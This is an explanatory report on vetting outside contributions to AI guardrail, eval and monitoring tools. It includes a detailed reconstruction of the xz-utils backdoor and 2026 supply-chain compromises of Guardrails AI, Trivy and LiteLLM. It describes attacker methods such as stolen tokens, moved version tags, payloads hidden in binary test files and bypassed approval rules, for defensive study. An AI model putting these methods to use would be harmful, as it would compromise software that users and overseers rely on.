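# Vetting third-party contributions to AI safety and security tooling

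## Guardrails, evals and monitors, and what outsiders contribute to them

A company that builds a product on a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) usually puts other software around the model. Some of it tests the model before release, some filters its inputs and outputs, and some monitors what it does once people are using it. Much of this software is open source, which means anyone may read the code and propose changes. Researchers, hobbyists and firms with a service to sell all submit changes, and the people who run each project must vet them, or decide which to accept. Vetting matters more than usual here because other people rely on this software when they judge whether an AI system is safe.

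### Three kinds of tool

A guardrail is software that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks or flags some of them. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source Python library from the chip maker NVIDIA, is a popular example. pepy.tech's *nemoguardrails* (2026) counts about 479,000 downloads in 30 days, including some by automated build systems. A developer places the library between an application and its model. Input checks (which NVIDIA calls "rails") can refuse a user's message or alter it, for example by masking an email address, before it reaches the model. The model's answer then passes through output rails on its way back. Other rails steer the dialogue, screen documents the system has retrieved, and check its calls to outside tools.

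An eval is a repeatable test of an AI model, made of tasks, a procedure for running them and a scorer that decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. A benchmark is a published eval that people use to compare models or tools. *Inspect*, an open-source framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly divides an eval into a dataset of questions and target answers, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that grades it. In one introductory example, the model gets a command line on an isolated Linux machine and must find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The scorer passes the model if the flag appears in its submitted answer. When answers are free-form and can't be graded by a simple text match, the scorer can itself be a language model, usually called an LLM judge. The term also covers language models that serve as guardrails.

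A monitor is software that watches a deployed AI system's activity and raises alerts. Prempti, an experimental monitor from the team behind the security tool Falco, does this for coding agents, AI programs that read files, run commands and edit code on a developer's own computer. Grasso points out in *Introducing Prempti* that such an agent acts inside the user's session, with the user's permissions and credentials, and that most developers see only its chat output. Prempti intercepts each tool call (a request by the agent to run a command or touch a file) before it executes and checks it against written rules. In monitor mode it only logs the results, while in guardrails mode, the default, it can also block the call or ask the user to approve it.

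### From pull request to the user's machine

Version 0.21.0 of NeMo Guardrails came out on 12 March 2026, according to GitPedia's *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails* (2026). A first-time contributor submitted one of its new features, a rail for PolicyAI, which is a content-moderation service that checks text against policies its customers define. A contribution like this goes through several steps before it reaches users, and most open-source projects follow a similar process.

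The contributor starts with an issue, a public note that describes a problem or proposes a feature. NeMo Guardrails' *Contributing Guidelines* require one for every change. The contributor then copies the project's code, edits the copy and opens a pull request, a proposed change for a maintainer to review and accept or refuse. Maintainers have the authority to accept changes to a project and publish its releases. GitHub's *About pull requests* explains that the pull request page on the hosting site shows every changed line, the discussion and the results of automated checks such as tests and code scans.

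At least one NeMo Guardrails maintainer then reviews the change and may ask for more work or more detail. The project also rejects public contributions that have neither a sign-off nor a cryptographic signature. The sign-off is a promise about copyright, in which the contributor certifies a right to submit the work under the project's licence. The signature ties the work to whoever holds a particular key. Neither is evidence that the code is safe, though either could easily be mistaken for a security check.

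If the reviewer is satisfied, a maintainer merges the pull request into the project's shared code. In NeMo Guardrails, the change joins a development branch and waits there for the next release. An automated system called the build pipeline then tests the project's code and turns it into releases. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow*, a build tool takes a Python project's source code and a configuration file and produces new files, typically an archive of the source and a "wheel" that holds only what a user's computer needs. The publisher uploads these to the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software.

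Users install a release package, which can differ from the source code that reviewers read. A tool builds the package in a separate step, and nothing in the basic process forces it to match the source. The people behind the 2024 xz-utils backdoor exploited this gap. One way to close it is provenance, a verifiable record of who made something, from what and by what process.

The last step is to run `pip install nemoguardrails`, which downloads and unpacks the package. Since the command specifies no version, a new user normally gets the latest release. A more careful user can pin the dependency to one exact version so that it cannot change unnoticed. Either way, the library's code now runs with that user's permissions.

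The PolicyAI code contributed to NeMo Guardrails sends text to an outside company's service, using a secret key that the user must supply, according to NVIDIA's *PolicyAI Integration*. If the service is down, the rail raises an error. The documentation submitted with the pull request leaves users to choose between failing open (text goes through unchecked) and failing closed (nothing goes through). A reviewer of such a change has to consider these behaviors as well as whether the code runs.

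### Detection rules, datasets and benchmarks

A detection rule is a written pattern or condition that specifies what a guardrail or monitor should flag. NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* describes rules in a format called YARA, which many security teams already use. Each rule lists strings to look for and combines them in a Boolean expression (ands, ors and nots). The library ships with rules for four kinds of dangerous model output, including Python code and database commands that another program might execute. When a rule matches, the guardrail either rejects the whole text or removes the offending part.

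A rule of this sort is only a pattern, so the only harm it can do by itself is to match too much or too little. Contributions often include code as well, as the PolicyAI rail did, and that code can do anything the user can do, including reading files, using stored passwords and opening network connections. A guardrail is an unusually sensitive place to run such code because every prompt and every answer passes through it.

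Bare patterns still deserve a close reading. Grasso's post includes a sample rule against commands that feed text into a shell, the program that executes typed commands. It matches three strings, each with a space before the shell's name. Eight days after the launch, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Falco, published *Introducing Prempti* (2026), which includes a longer version that also matches the same strings without the space. The shorter rule looks reasonable, and a hurried reviewer would probably have approved it.

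Datasets affect these tools more indirectly. Many guardrails rely on a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort text into categories such as "harmful" and "harmless". If the labels are wrong, the classifier learns the wrong boundary, and reviewing the code won't reveal the error. Deliberately tampering with data so that a model trained on it misbehaves is called data poisoning. Datasets also supply the questions and answers in evals, where a wrong answer key shifts every score. Data can also change after review. The UK AI Security Institute's introductory example loads its questions from a dataset on the sharing site Hugging Face each time it runs, without specifying a fixed version, so a maintainer who approved the example would also have approved any later changes to that dataset.

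A contributed benchmark combines a dataset, code and a scorer. The code runs on the evaluator's computer. Inspect can confine the commands that a *model* issues to a sandbox, an isolated environment, but the file that defines the test is ordinary Python and runs outside it. In a safety benchmark, the scorer determines what counts as safe, and small choices in its design have large effects. For example, a scorer for mathematics problems in the Inspect tutorial looks for the model's answer on a line in a set format and marks the response incorrect if it finds none, even when the mathematics is right. One of Inspect's built-in LLM judges uses the model under test to grade its own answers by default, though the person running the eval can name a different grader. The tutorial documents that default, but someone who reads only the final score would not know about it.

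One reason to accept outside benchmarks despite these risks is to avoid duplicated work and a lack of peer review. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, which introduces a collection of community-contributed evals, that both problems arose when organisations kept their own separate versions.

### Backdoors, inflated claims and honest mistakes

Something can be wrong with a contribution in three quite different ways.

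A backdoor is hidden behaviour, added deliberately, that appears only under conditions its author chose. Ordinary tests tend to miss it because they are unlikely to create those conditions. To find one, a reviewer has to treat the contributor as a possible adversary by checking what the code can access, asking why an odd-looking file is there, and comparing the release package with the source.

A performance claim is inflated if the tool does worse than claimed in a fair, independent test. For example, a guardrail's documentation might say that it stops 99% of harmful requests. Reading the code reveals very little about whether that figure is accurate, because the code may contain nothing hidden and do exactly what it appears to do. To check the figure, reviewers need to run the guardrail on examples that the contributor neither chose nor saw.

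Honest mistakes are different again, because nobody is hiding anything and the contributor will usually be glad to hear about the problem. Tests with known answers and a second pair of eyes are the natural remedies. NeMo Guardrails has had its share. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for 0.21.0 record that a component connecting the library to AI agents silently dropped content when a rail returned a "modified" result. After the fix, the cleaned text takes the place of the original message. (That component was itself new in 0.21.0, so the bug was probably confined to the development version.)

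A rule that misses something may be sabotage, salesmanship or a mistake, and a reviewer can rarely tell which from the changed lines. A check for one also does little to catch the others. Verifying a contributor's identity does not catch their typos, and a backdoored classifier will pass a fair performance test if the test data never includes the condition that triggers the backdoor.

### Why faults stay hidden

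A flaw in a safety tool is harder to notice than a broken web server, where pages stop loading and people complain. The flawed tool keeps running and reports that it has found nothing, as a working tool does when there is nothing to find. In the extreme case, a guardrail has no checks at all, yet the application works and users get their answers. NVIDIA's project page notes that a NeMo Guardrails configuration without any rails essentially forwards requests to the model.

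Routine use does not help much, because logs show only what a tool flagged, not what it missed. Grasso sensibly recommends running Prempti in monitor mode for a few sessions and tuning the rules before turning on blocking, but the log makes it much easier to spot rules that match too often than rules that match too rarely.

An invented example shows how an honest mistake can get through in these conditions. NVIDIA's *Regular Expression Detection Integration* includes a pattern that matches US Social Security numbers as three, two and four digits separated by hyphens. In the example, a bank's chatbot uses such a rule to stop real numbers from leaking into its answers. The rule also keeps blocking harmless answers that quote a made-up sample number from the bank's help pages. A volunteer submits a fix that makes the rule ignore any answer containing the word "example", which appears on every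 help page with the sample number. But chatbots often write "for example", and any answer with that phrase could now leak a real number.

Suppose that in one week the chatbot gives 10,000 harmless answers, 200 of which quote the sample number, and 50 answers that leak a real number. Of those 50, 15 happen to contain "for example". Two measures describe the fix's effect. The detection rate is the share of bad items that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags.

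| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks flagged | 50 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Detection rate | 100% | 70% |
| Harmless answers flagged | 200 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 0% |
| Total alerts in the log | 250 | 35 |

The change looks like a success to the maintainers because complaints stop and all 35 remaining alerts are correct. The new rule also handles both tests the volunteer supplied, a help-page answer that should pass and a plain leak that should not. But the log doesn't record the 15 leaks the rule misses. An exception for the sample number instead of the word would have avoided the problem, and one more test, with a leaked number in a sentence containing "for example", would have exposed it.

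That extra test is an example of a general remedy, giving the tool something it should catch and checking whether it does. McRee (2026), in *numbat*, did this with another open-source monitor, from the AI company Perplexity. He picked a rule against scanning a network for connected machines, had a coding agent run such a scan, and confirmed that an alert appeared in the records. The test took one prompt, but it covered only one rule and one obvious case, and a rule with too broad an exception would pass such a test.

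### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about which checks catch which problems comes from several kinds of work, each with different limitations. A case report reconstructs one real incident. It proves that such an incident can happen and often shows which check eventually caught it, but it doesn't show how often such incidents happen, and incidents that nobody noticed never become case reports. In an experiment, researchers plant flaws in known locations and measure what share a reviewer or tool finds. This detection rate may not carry over to ordinary work, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones and participants may read more carefully than usual.

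Audits count the mistakes in an existing benchmark or tool. The mistakes are real, which is a great advantage over planted ones, but auditors may pick targets they already suspect, so an error rate for one benchmark is a poor guide to the rest. Researchers can survey maintainers about whether they have time for this kind of checking, though the results depend on who replies and what they remember. Repository studies use the public record instead, such as how many pull requests arrive and how long they wait, but cannot measure how closely anyone read the code.

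Documented practice, finally, means a project's written rules, such as the NeMo Guardrails requirement that at least one maintainer review each change. These rules are good evidence of what a project requires, weak evidence that busy people follow them every time, and by themselves no evidence that following them works.

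## The xz-utils backdoor

The most closely studied case of a contributor planting a backdoor in open-source software is that of XZ Utils, a set of file compression programs. Linux systems rely widely on it and its library, liblzma, which other programs can use to compress files. A contributor who went by the name Jia Tan helped the project for more than two years, became its second maintainer, and published two releases containing a backdoor in February and March 2024. Although XZ Utils is not AI software, the code took the same route that a change to a guardrail or an eval would, from patch to release package to user. Investigators have since examined most of the public record, so we can say fairly precisely which checks could have stopped it.

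The attacker's real target was OpenSSH, a program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself. But the message that made the attack public, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), explains that Debian and several other distributions (packaged versions of Linux) modify OpenSSH to work with systemd, the program that starts and stops services. A systemd library loads liblzma, so code in the compression library ran inside the login server. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the backdoor let whoever held a particular private key run any command on an affected server without logging in.

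### A tired maintainer and a helpful stranger

Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009, unpaid and mostly alone. Jia Tan sent a first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, adding a small file of text-editor settings. More patches followed, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) says they seem fine even in retrospect. Collin started merging them in early 2022.

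On 22 April 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that patches sat there for years, though Collin had already merged four of Jia Tan's. Most of the pressure came in May and June, from Kumar and from a "Dennis Ens", who started by asking whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. On 7 June, Kumar wrote that the project would make no progress until it had a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health issues limited what he could do, and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, added that "the community desires more", and suggested that Collin hand over one of the two versions. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

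Cox thinks these accounts were probably fakes. He cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in leaked data. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) counted eight newcomers to the mailing list during the phase that began in early 2022, six of whom were active only then. They found no direct link between the other accounts and Jia Tan, so the case for a coordinated campaign is circumstantial, though I doubt many people who read the emails in order would call it a coincidence.

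### Taking over the machinery

By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was merging commits (recorded changes to the code) directly into the project. Przymus and Durieux date Jia Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, but Cox dates it to 18 March 2023. Collin's own audit, *XZ Utils review notes* (2024), suggests both dates are too early for the release packages. Jia Tan signed the version label for the March 2023 release, 5.4.2, but Collin built and signed the package himself. The pre-attack packages he attributes to Jia Tan are 5.4.3 to 5.4.6 and 5.2.12. Who built each package matters because the attacker eventually hid a vital piece of the backdoor in a package.

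Accounts also conflict about the project's GitHub organisation, the shared account that owned its repositories. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created it in December 2022, whereas Cox writes that Jia Tan joined it in October. Either way, the project's bug reports, pull requests and releases moved to an organisation that Jia Tan largely ran. Jia Tan's email address also replaced Collin's in the form for reporting problems, and the same happened when the website moved to GitHub in January 2024. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Jia Tan became the project's main contact at OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds open-source programs malformed input to find bugs. Security problems reported through these channels would have gone to the attacker.

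The attacker's access to the project was limited. Collin (2024), in *xz backdoor*, says that only he ever had access to the main project website and to his own copy of the Git repositories, which store the source code and its history. When GitHub shut the project down after the discovery, he could keep working from that copy.

In June 2023 a new contributor, "Hans Jansen", submitted code that lets the library pick the fastest version of a function when a program starts. The backdoor later depended on this feature. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the patches were a genuine improvement. Cox is more suspicious, because Jansen returned in March 2024 to urge Debian to adopt the backdoored release and otherwise has no presence online.

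Jia Tan then asked OSS-Fuzz to switch the feature off during its tests, saying the two were incompatible. Lins and colleagues report that the incompatibility was real. They also report that a bot labelled the request "ready to merge" because it came from a listed contact with a history of contributions, and that the OSS-Fuzz team merged it soon afterwards. The bot's rule saves reviewers time, but it only checks who submitted the request.

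### Where the backdoor was

Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024, and Collin's notes also place the first preparatory commit in that month. Most of the backdoor's code arrived on 23 February inside two binary test files. A compression library needs such files, some deliberately damaged, to check that it handles them properly. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project's documentation had stated that many of its test files were made by hand, so they had no source code to review.

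Version 5.6.0 came out the next day. Its release package contained a modified build file that was absent from the Git source. When a distribution built the package, this file extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into the library. The Git source also included the test files, but not the step that activated them.

A smaller piece of sabotage went in a few days later. A stray full stop in the build configuration caused the check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program can access, to fail even on computers that had it. The build still succeeded, but without the protection. Nobody seems to know what this was for.

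Debian added 5.6.0 to its development version on 26 February. By 4 March, Red Hat's distributions were seeing errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory mistakes, that pointed to the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan published a supposed fix on 8 March. The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files, saying the new versions would be easier to reproduce, and released 5.6.1. Meanwhile, the systemd developers had merged a change that would have stopped their library from loading liblzma, which apparently would have defeated the attack. Cox relays speculation that this change made the attacker hurry.

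### Discovery and clean-up

Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL database developer at Microsoft, says in his post that he is not a security researcher. He had noticed that logins on his Debian test systems were using a lot of processor time, and had also seen some Valgrind errors. Login attempts that should have failed in 0.3 seconds were taking 0.8. He first suspected Debian's packaging, then traced the problem to the XZ project. He told Debian and a private security list for distributions on 28 March 2024 and went public the next day. He did not report it to XZ Utils because someone with authority there appeared to be involved.

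The first bad release had been out for 33 days. It had mostly reached pre-release systems, including Debian's testing and unstable versions and the Fedora 40 beta. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March, then halted its builds to rebuild the build machines. GitHub suspended both maintainers' accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April.

Collin then reviewed Jia Tan's commits and marked most of them "OK" in his notes. In other entries he complained about untidy code, or about additions that he found useless but had accepted because Jia Tan kept insisting. He found nothing malicious in the earlier packages that Jia Tan had built. On 29 May he published clean releases along with the finished notes. Removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping eight commits. He left the files in because they do nothing without the build step, which was never in Git.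 He has been writing a longer article on what others can learn from the case but has not yet published it.

As for the culprit, Fortune (2024) reported in mid-April that nobody knew who Jia Tan was and thought a state-sponsored operation probable.

### What each check could have seen

The table compares the main steps of the attack with ordinary checks. The middle column lists checks that could have worked, but only if somebody had done them carefully and drawn the right conclusion.

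| Step | Could have seen it | Would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful patches, from 2021 | Nothing, as the patches were sound | Code review, tests |
| Pressure from unknown accounts, 2022 | Looking up who was complaining | Any check on code |
| Switching off part of the fuzzing, 2023 | Asking what the tests would no longer cover | Confirming that a maintainer made the request |
| Binary test files, 2024 | Requiring the program that generates each file | Reading the changed lines, running the tests |
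| Build step found only in the package | Comparing the package with one built from Git | Reviewing Git, verifying the signature |
| Disabled Landlock protection | Testing that the protection switches on | Checking that the build succeeds |
| Backdoor running inside OpenSSH | Timing logins, running Valgrind | Testing that compression works |

Signatures did not stop the attack because Jia Tan signed both bad releases with a genuine key that the project trusted. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which uses xz as a test case for its own security model, concludes that no signature check at installation would have given grounds to reject them. The paper also argues that requiring independent parties to sign as well would have made the attack harder, but it did not test this on a reconstruction of the attack.

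The most debated check is comparing the release package with Git, which was far from automatic in 2024. Lins and colleagues examined roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on and found that only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates directly from Git. Most of the others used packages that developers had prepared separately, as XZ did.

Kekäläinen, a Debian developer, doubts in *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* that comparing the release with its Git source would have exposed the backdoor. He shows that even a recent, clean XZ release differs from its Git source by dozens of files, including a generated script of more than 26,000 lines. The malicious step was in a type of file that build tools routinely add, and the only oddity he could point to was a version number that was too high. His verdict is "not detectable with reasonable effort". Josefsson,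 in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, likewise calls this sort of auditing hard and boring. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, agrees that differences between the files are too common to be a useful warning sign, and proposes instead building the software from both the release and the Git source and comparing the results.

I think Collin's notes support a somewhat more hopeful view, at least for someone who knows the project well. Before version 5.4.5 came out, he compared Jia Tan's package with one he had built himself. The files had the wrong ownership details, and when he asked about this, Jia Tan wouldn't admit to what looked like a trivial mistake. Since the contents were otherwise fine, Collin let the release go ahead. The same comparison on 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the altered build file, because his own tools would have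 generated the standard version. A Debian volunteer importing the finished package had no such copy to compare it with.

A different objection came up within days of the disclosure, in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), a discussion on a Debian mailing list. Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had been building from Git, the attacker would have put the build step in Git. Another participant replied that more developers now build and test from Git, so somebody might have noticed. That seems right, and forcing an attacker to work where reviewers look must help a little, but reviewers may not recognise what they see. The stray full stop was in Git all along. Git's records list Collin as the committer of that change, and his notes report no sign that anyone forged such records, so an expert second reader very likely had the sabotage in front of him and missed it.

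The test files are an even harder problem. Freund pointed out that no test in 5.6.0 used them, but a reviewer might have missed this because, as Collin's notes explain, the project's test script automatically tries to decompress whatever files are in the folder. A reviewer who asked what the files were for could have got a true and reassuring answer. Guardrails and evals also contain many files that reviewers can't check by reading, such as classifier weights.

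### Could anyone have told Jia Tan from a keen volunteer?

Przymus and Durieux aimed to reconstruct all of the attacker's public behaviour. They collected 1,020 commits, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, labelled the recorded interactions by hand, and used software to classify more than 91,000 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translations. They date Jia Tan's activity from 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, which is about two years and five months, although they report it as "2.6 years".

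Eight commits were malicious, all from 2024. Most of what Jia Tan contributed over the whole period was documentation and translation. Counting by lines may overstate that share, since translation files are long, and Collin's notes describe a good deal of real programming. Still, the strategy makes sense, because such work keeps a contributor visible without inviting much scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux list behaviour that looks suspicious in retrospect, such as rapidly growing expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but conclude that it is often indistinguishable from that of skilled enthusiasts.

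*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) comes closer to the opposite conclusion. It draws on the project's commits, issues and emails from 2008 to 2025 and calls Jia Tan's changes "both substantial and anomalous" compared with Collin's. It also finds that Jia Tan's influence over the code peaked around the times the malicious parts were added.

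Collin is a poor baseline for judging whether Jia Tan's activity was anomalous. He was a single overstretched maintainer whose slow pace was the reason for bringing in help, so almost any energetic newcomer would have looked anomalous beside him. Settling the question would require comparing Jia Tan with honest people who became co-maintainers of other projects. *Beneath the Mask* (2025), which addresses the problem of finding personas like Jia Tan from contribution data, notes that nobody had yet tried to automate the search in other projects' repositories.

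Even a good detector would flag mostly innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 5,000 projects each take on a new co-maintainer in a year and five of the newcomers are attackers. A detector that catches all five and wrongly flags only 2% of the honest ones would flag about 105 people, 100 of them innocent volunteers. Somebody would have to investigate each person, and presumably some of the innocent volunteers would quit if they found out.

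People also find false clues in hindsight. After the disclosure, they searched the time zones recorded on commits for hints about who Jia Tan was. According to Collin, Jia Tan had put one of the commits considered suspicious in Collin's name, by agreement, because Collin had written a significant part of it.

I agree with Przymus and Durieux about the contributions themselves. But a project can notice accounts like the ones that applied the pressure without any statistics, because it is unusual for strangers with no history to lobby for a change of maintainer. This isn't proof of bad intent, since many honest users have no visible history either.

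Practitioners have taken different lessons from this. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that some participants at an industry meeting said they now assume any commit could be malicious, whoever sent it. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting a few months later stressed identifying who is behind a piece of software and whether to trust them. The xz case supports the first approach, at least where trust rests on a record of good work, because Jia Tan had an excellent one. A requirement to prove legal identity would have been harder to get past. Lins and colleagues suggest asking for such proof when a contributor becomes a maintainer, but add that an attacker could steal an identity, or bribe or extort its owner into lending it.

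### How many others there might be

Kekäläinen thinks that without the half-second delay the backdoor would most likely have gone unnoticed for months or years. Many people have concluded that there must be others like it. Kekäläinen fears that Debian contains similar backdoors, and Lins and colleagues write that the security community must assume comparable attacks are under way elsewhere.

That is a sensible working assumption, but a lucky discovery is very weak evidence of the actual number. The xz backdoor was found because it was slow and triggered Valgrind errors, and after one such clumsy case there could be no others or dozens. I also wouldn't call the discovery pure luck. An automated tool had been reporting errors for over three weeks, several people were looking into them, and Freund kept investigating an odd measurement. We can't know whether someone else would have found the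 backdoor by the summer.

The case is also a limited guide to which checks work, because the attacker had evidently studied how people inspect this kind of software and hid the backdoor accordingly. If every distribution had been comparing packages with Git in 2024, the attacker would have hidden it elsewhere, and the table above would have different entries.

There is a little evidence from outside xz. On 15 April 2024 the heads of two open-source foundations issued a joint warning, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024). OpenJS, which hosts JavaScript projects, had received a series of similar emails under different names. The sender or senders urged it to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, which they never specified, and wanted to become maintainers. OpenJS staff recognised a similar pattern at two other JavaScript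 projects outside the foundation and alerted the US government's cybersecurity agency.

Ginn and Arasaratnam list warning signs, among them endorsements from unknown accounts, unreadable binary files in pull requests and a false sense of urgency. They wrote the list two weeks after the xz backdoor became public and took several of the examples from it, so the list's close fit to xz doesn't show how well it would work on a new case. They recommend that a second developer review changes even when a maintainer submits them, but concede that their security recommendations won't stop a persistent social engineering attack.

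The emails show that other people were trying to persuade popular projects to give them access. OpenJS gave them none, so it is unknown whether they meant to plant malicious code. They had done hardly any work on the project they wanted to run, which made them much easier to turn down than Jia Tan.

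## Attacks on AI safety and security tools

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust before planting the XZ backdoor. The people who attacked AI tooling in 2025 and 2026 mostly skipped that stage and stole credentials from people the projects already trusted. The public cases closest to guardrails, evals and monitors involve a guardrail library, a security scanner, a gateway that carries traffic to language models, and a coding assistant. A further case, in which an AI agent sent fixes to dozens of projects, was not an attack, but it is relevant to how fast a stranger can now build a good record.

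### Guardrails AI, May 2026

Guardrails AI is a Python library that, like NeMo Guardrails, checks the inputs and outputs of a language model. At about 6 pm Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, to PyPI. Security researchers found it within about two hours, according to the maintainers' account, *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (GitHub, 2026). PyPI then quarantined the project, which blocked new installations. The incident is listed as CVE-2026-45758 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

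In *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, the security vendor Gurucul compared the malicious release of guardrails-ai with the previous one and reported only one change, about 15 extra lines in a single file. On Linux, those lines fetched and ran another program whenever an application loaded the library. In a note included in OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), Google's open-source security team reported that the program stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages.

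The maintainers do not explain in their GitHub notice how the attacker got in, but they refer readers to a fuller advisory in the project's repository. According to Gurucul, the advisory traces the attack to an employee's stolen GitHub access token. The attacker used the token to start automated jobs in several of the project's repositories, which exposed the secrets needed to publish on PyPI. By this account, the attacker did not need a reviewer to approve the malicious code.

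Nobody seems to have published a download count. The maintainers saw no requests to their own servers from the bad version and no evidence that user data had leaked through their systems, but the malicious code contacted a server outside the project, so data could have leaked without their seeing it. The maintainers told anyone who had installed 0.10.1 to treat the computer as compromised and replace every credential on it, and they scheduled all the API keys for their own hosted services to expire on 13 May. NVD's *CVE-2026-45758 Detail* (2026) lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 as safe.

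Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* (2026) attributes the attack on Guardrails AI to a criminal group called TeamPCP, which published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages in five hours that day. Most of the packages had nothing to do with AI safety, so the group probably did not choose Guardrails AI for being a guardrail.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

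Trivy is an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines, where it can often access the same passwords and tokens as the pipeline.

In late February 2026, attackers exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build system and stole a privileged access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy release and tamper with two add-ons that run Trivy inside GitHub's build system.

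A version label in Git is a pointer to a commit, and someone with enough access can move it. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on the main add-on, so a project that had asked for a version from 2022 now got malicious code without changing anything itself. Projects that had pinned the add-on to an exact commit did not get it. The malicious code ran first and copied the pipeline's secrets. The real scan then ran and produced its usual results, so users had no obvious reason to look further.

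The attackers copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits. A close look would still have exposed the forgeries, because GitHub had signed the originals but not the copies. Some of the copies were also dated 2021 but followed directly from a commit made in March 2026.

The Trivy team contained the attack in about three hours, though Aqua Security warns that the main add-on was unsafe for about twelve hours. Three days later the attackers got back in, published two more malicious versions and made some of the company's internal repositories public. Aqua has found no sign that they reached its commercial product. It builds that product on separate systems and adds open-source releases to it late, after a security review.

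LiteLLM was one of the projects that ran Trivy. LiteLLM gives applications a single interface to more than 100 language models, and can log the traffic and run guardrails on it. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM to PyPI, and a second soon afterwards. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to an upload token exposed through Trivy. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the same likely cause and reports that the attackers bypassed the project's build pipeline and never altered the source code on GitHub.

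The discovery resembles that of the xz backdoor. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how a user named McMahon found his computer out of memory shortly after Python started and traced the problem to the new LiteLLM package. A bug made the malware start endless copies of itself, and without that bug he might not have noticed anything.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first report arriving after 1 hour 19 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine, which fits its longer figure much better. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute across all versions. Over 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads is about 780 a minute, a little under half the usual rate. Over 40 minutes, it would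 be almost 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate.

PyPI estimates from the same numbers that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations specified no version and took the latest. Users of the project's official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, were not affected because the image pins its dependencies to specific versions.

The LiteLLM team paused releases, replaced its credentials and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also compared 40 earlier release packages with their source code in Git, and all 40 matched. This seems to have been manageable, perhaps because Python packages tend to contain fewer generated files than a release like XZ, for which some Debian developers thought such a comparison impractical. The comparison would also have exposed both malicious versions, since neither matched anything in Git. The team published a clean release from a rebuilt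 pipeline on 30 March.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

Seven months later, it was the rebuilt pipeline itself that "built, signed and published" a release containing malware (LiteLLM, 2026).

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally put the master key to an internal tool in a public repository. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation. From there the attacker also collected tokens from two engineers.

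The attacker's next steps were the closest any of these cases came to testing review under attack. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release system fetch its package from a malicious repository, and tried to get it approved. This failed because the repository strictly limited who could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and push the change through.

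A release also normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. The team had relaxed that rule the same week to speed up bug fixes, letting any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had tokens from two engineers. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, though this would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

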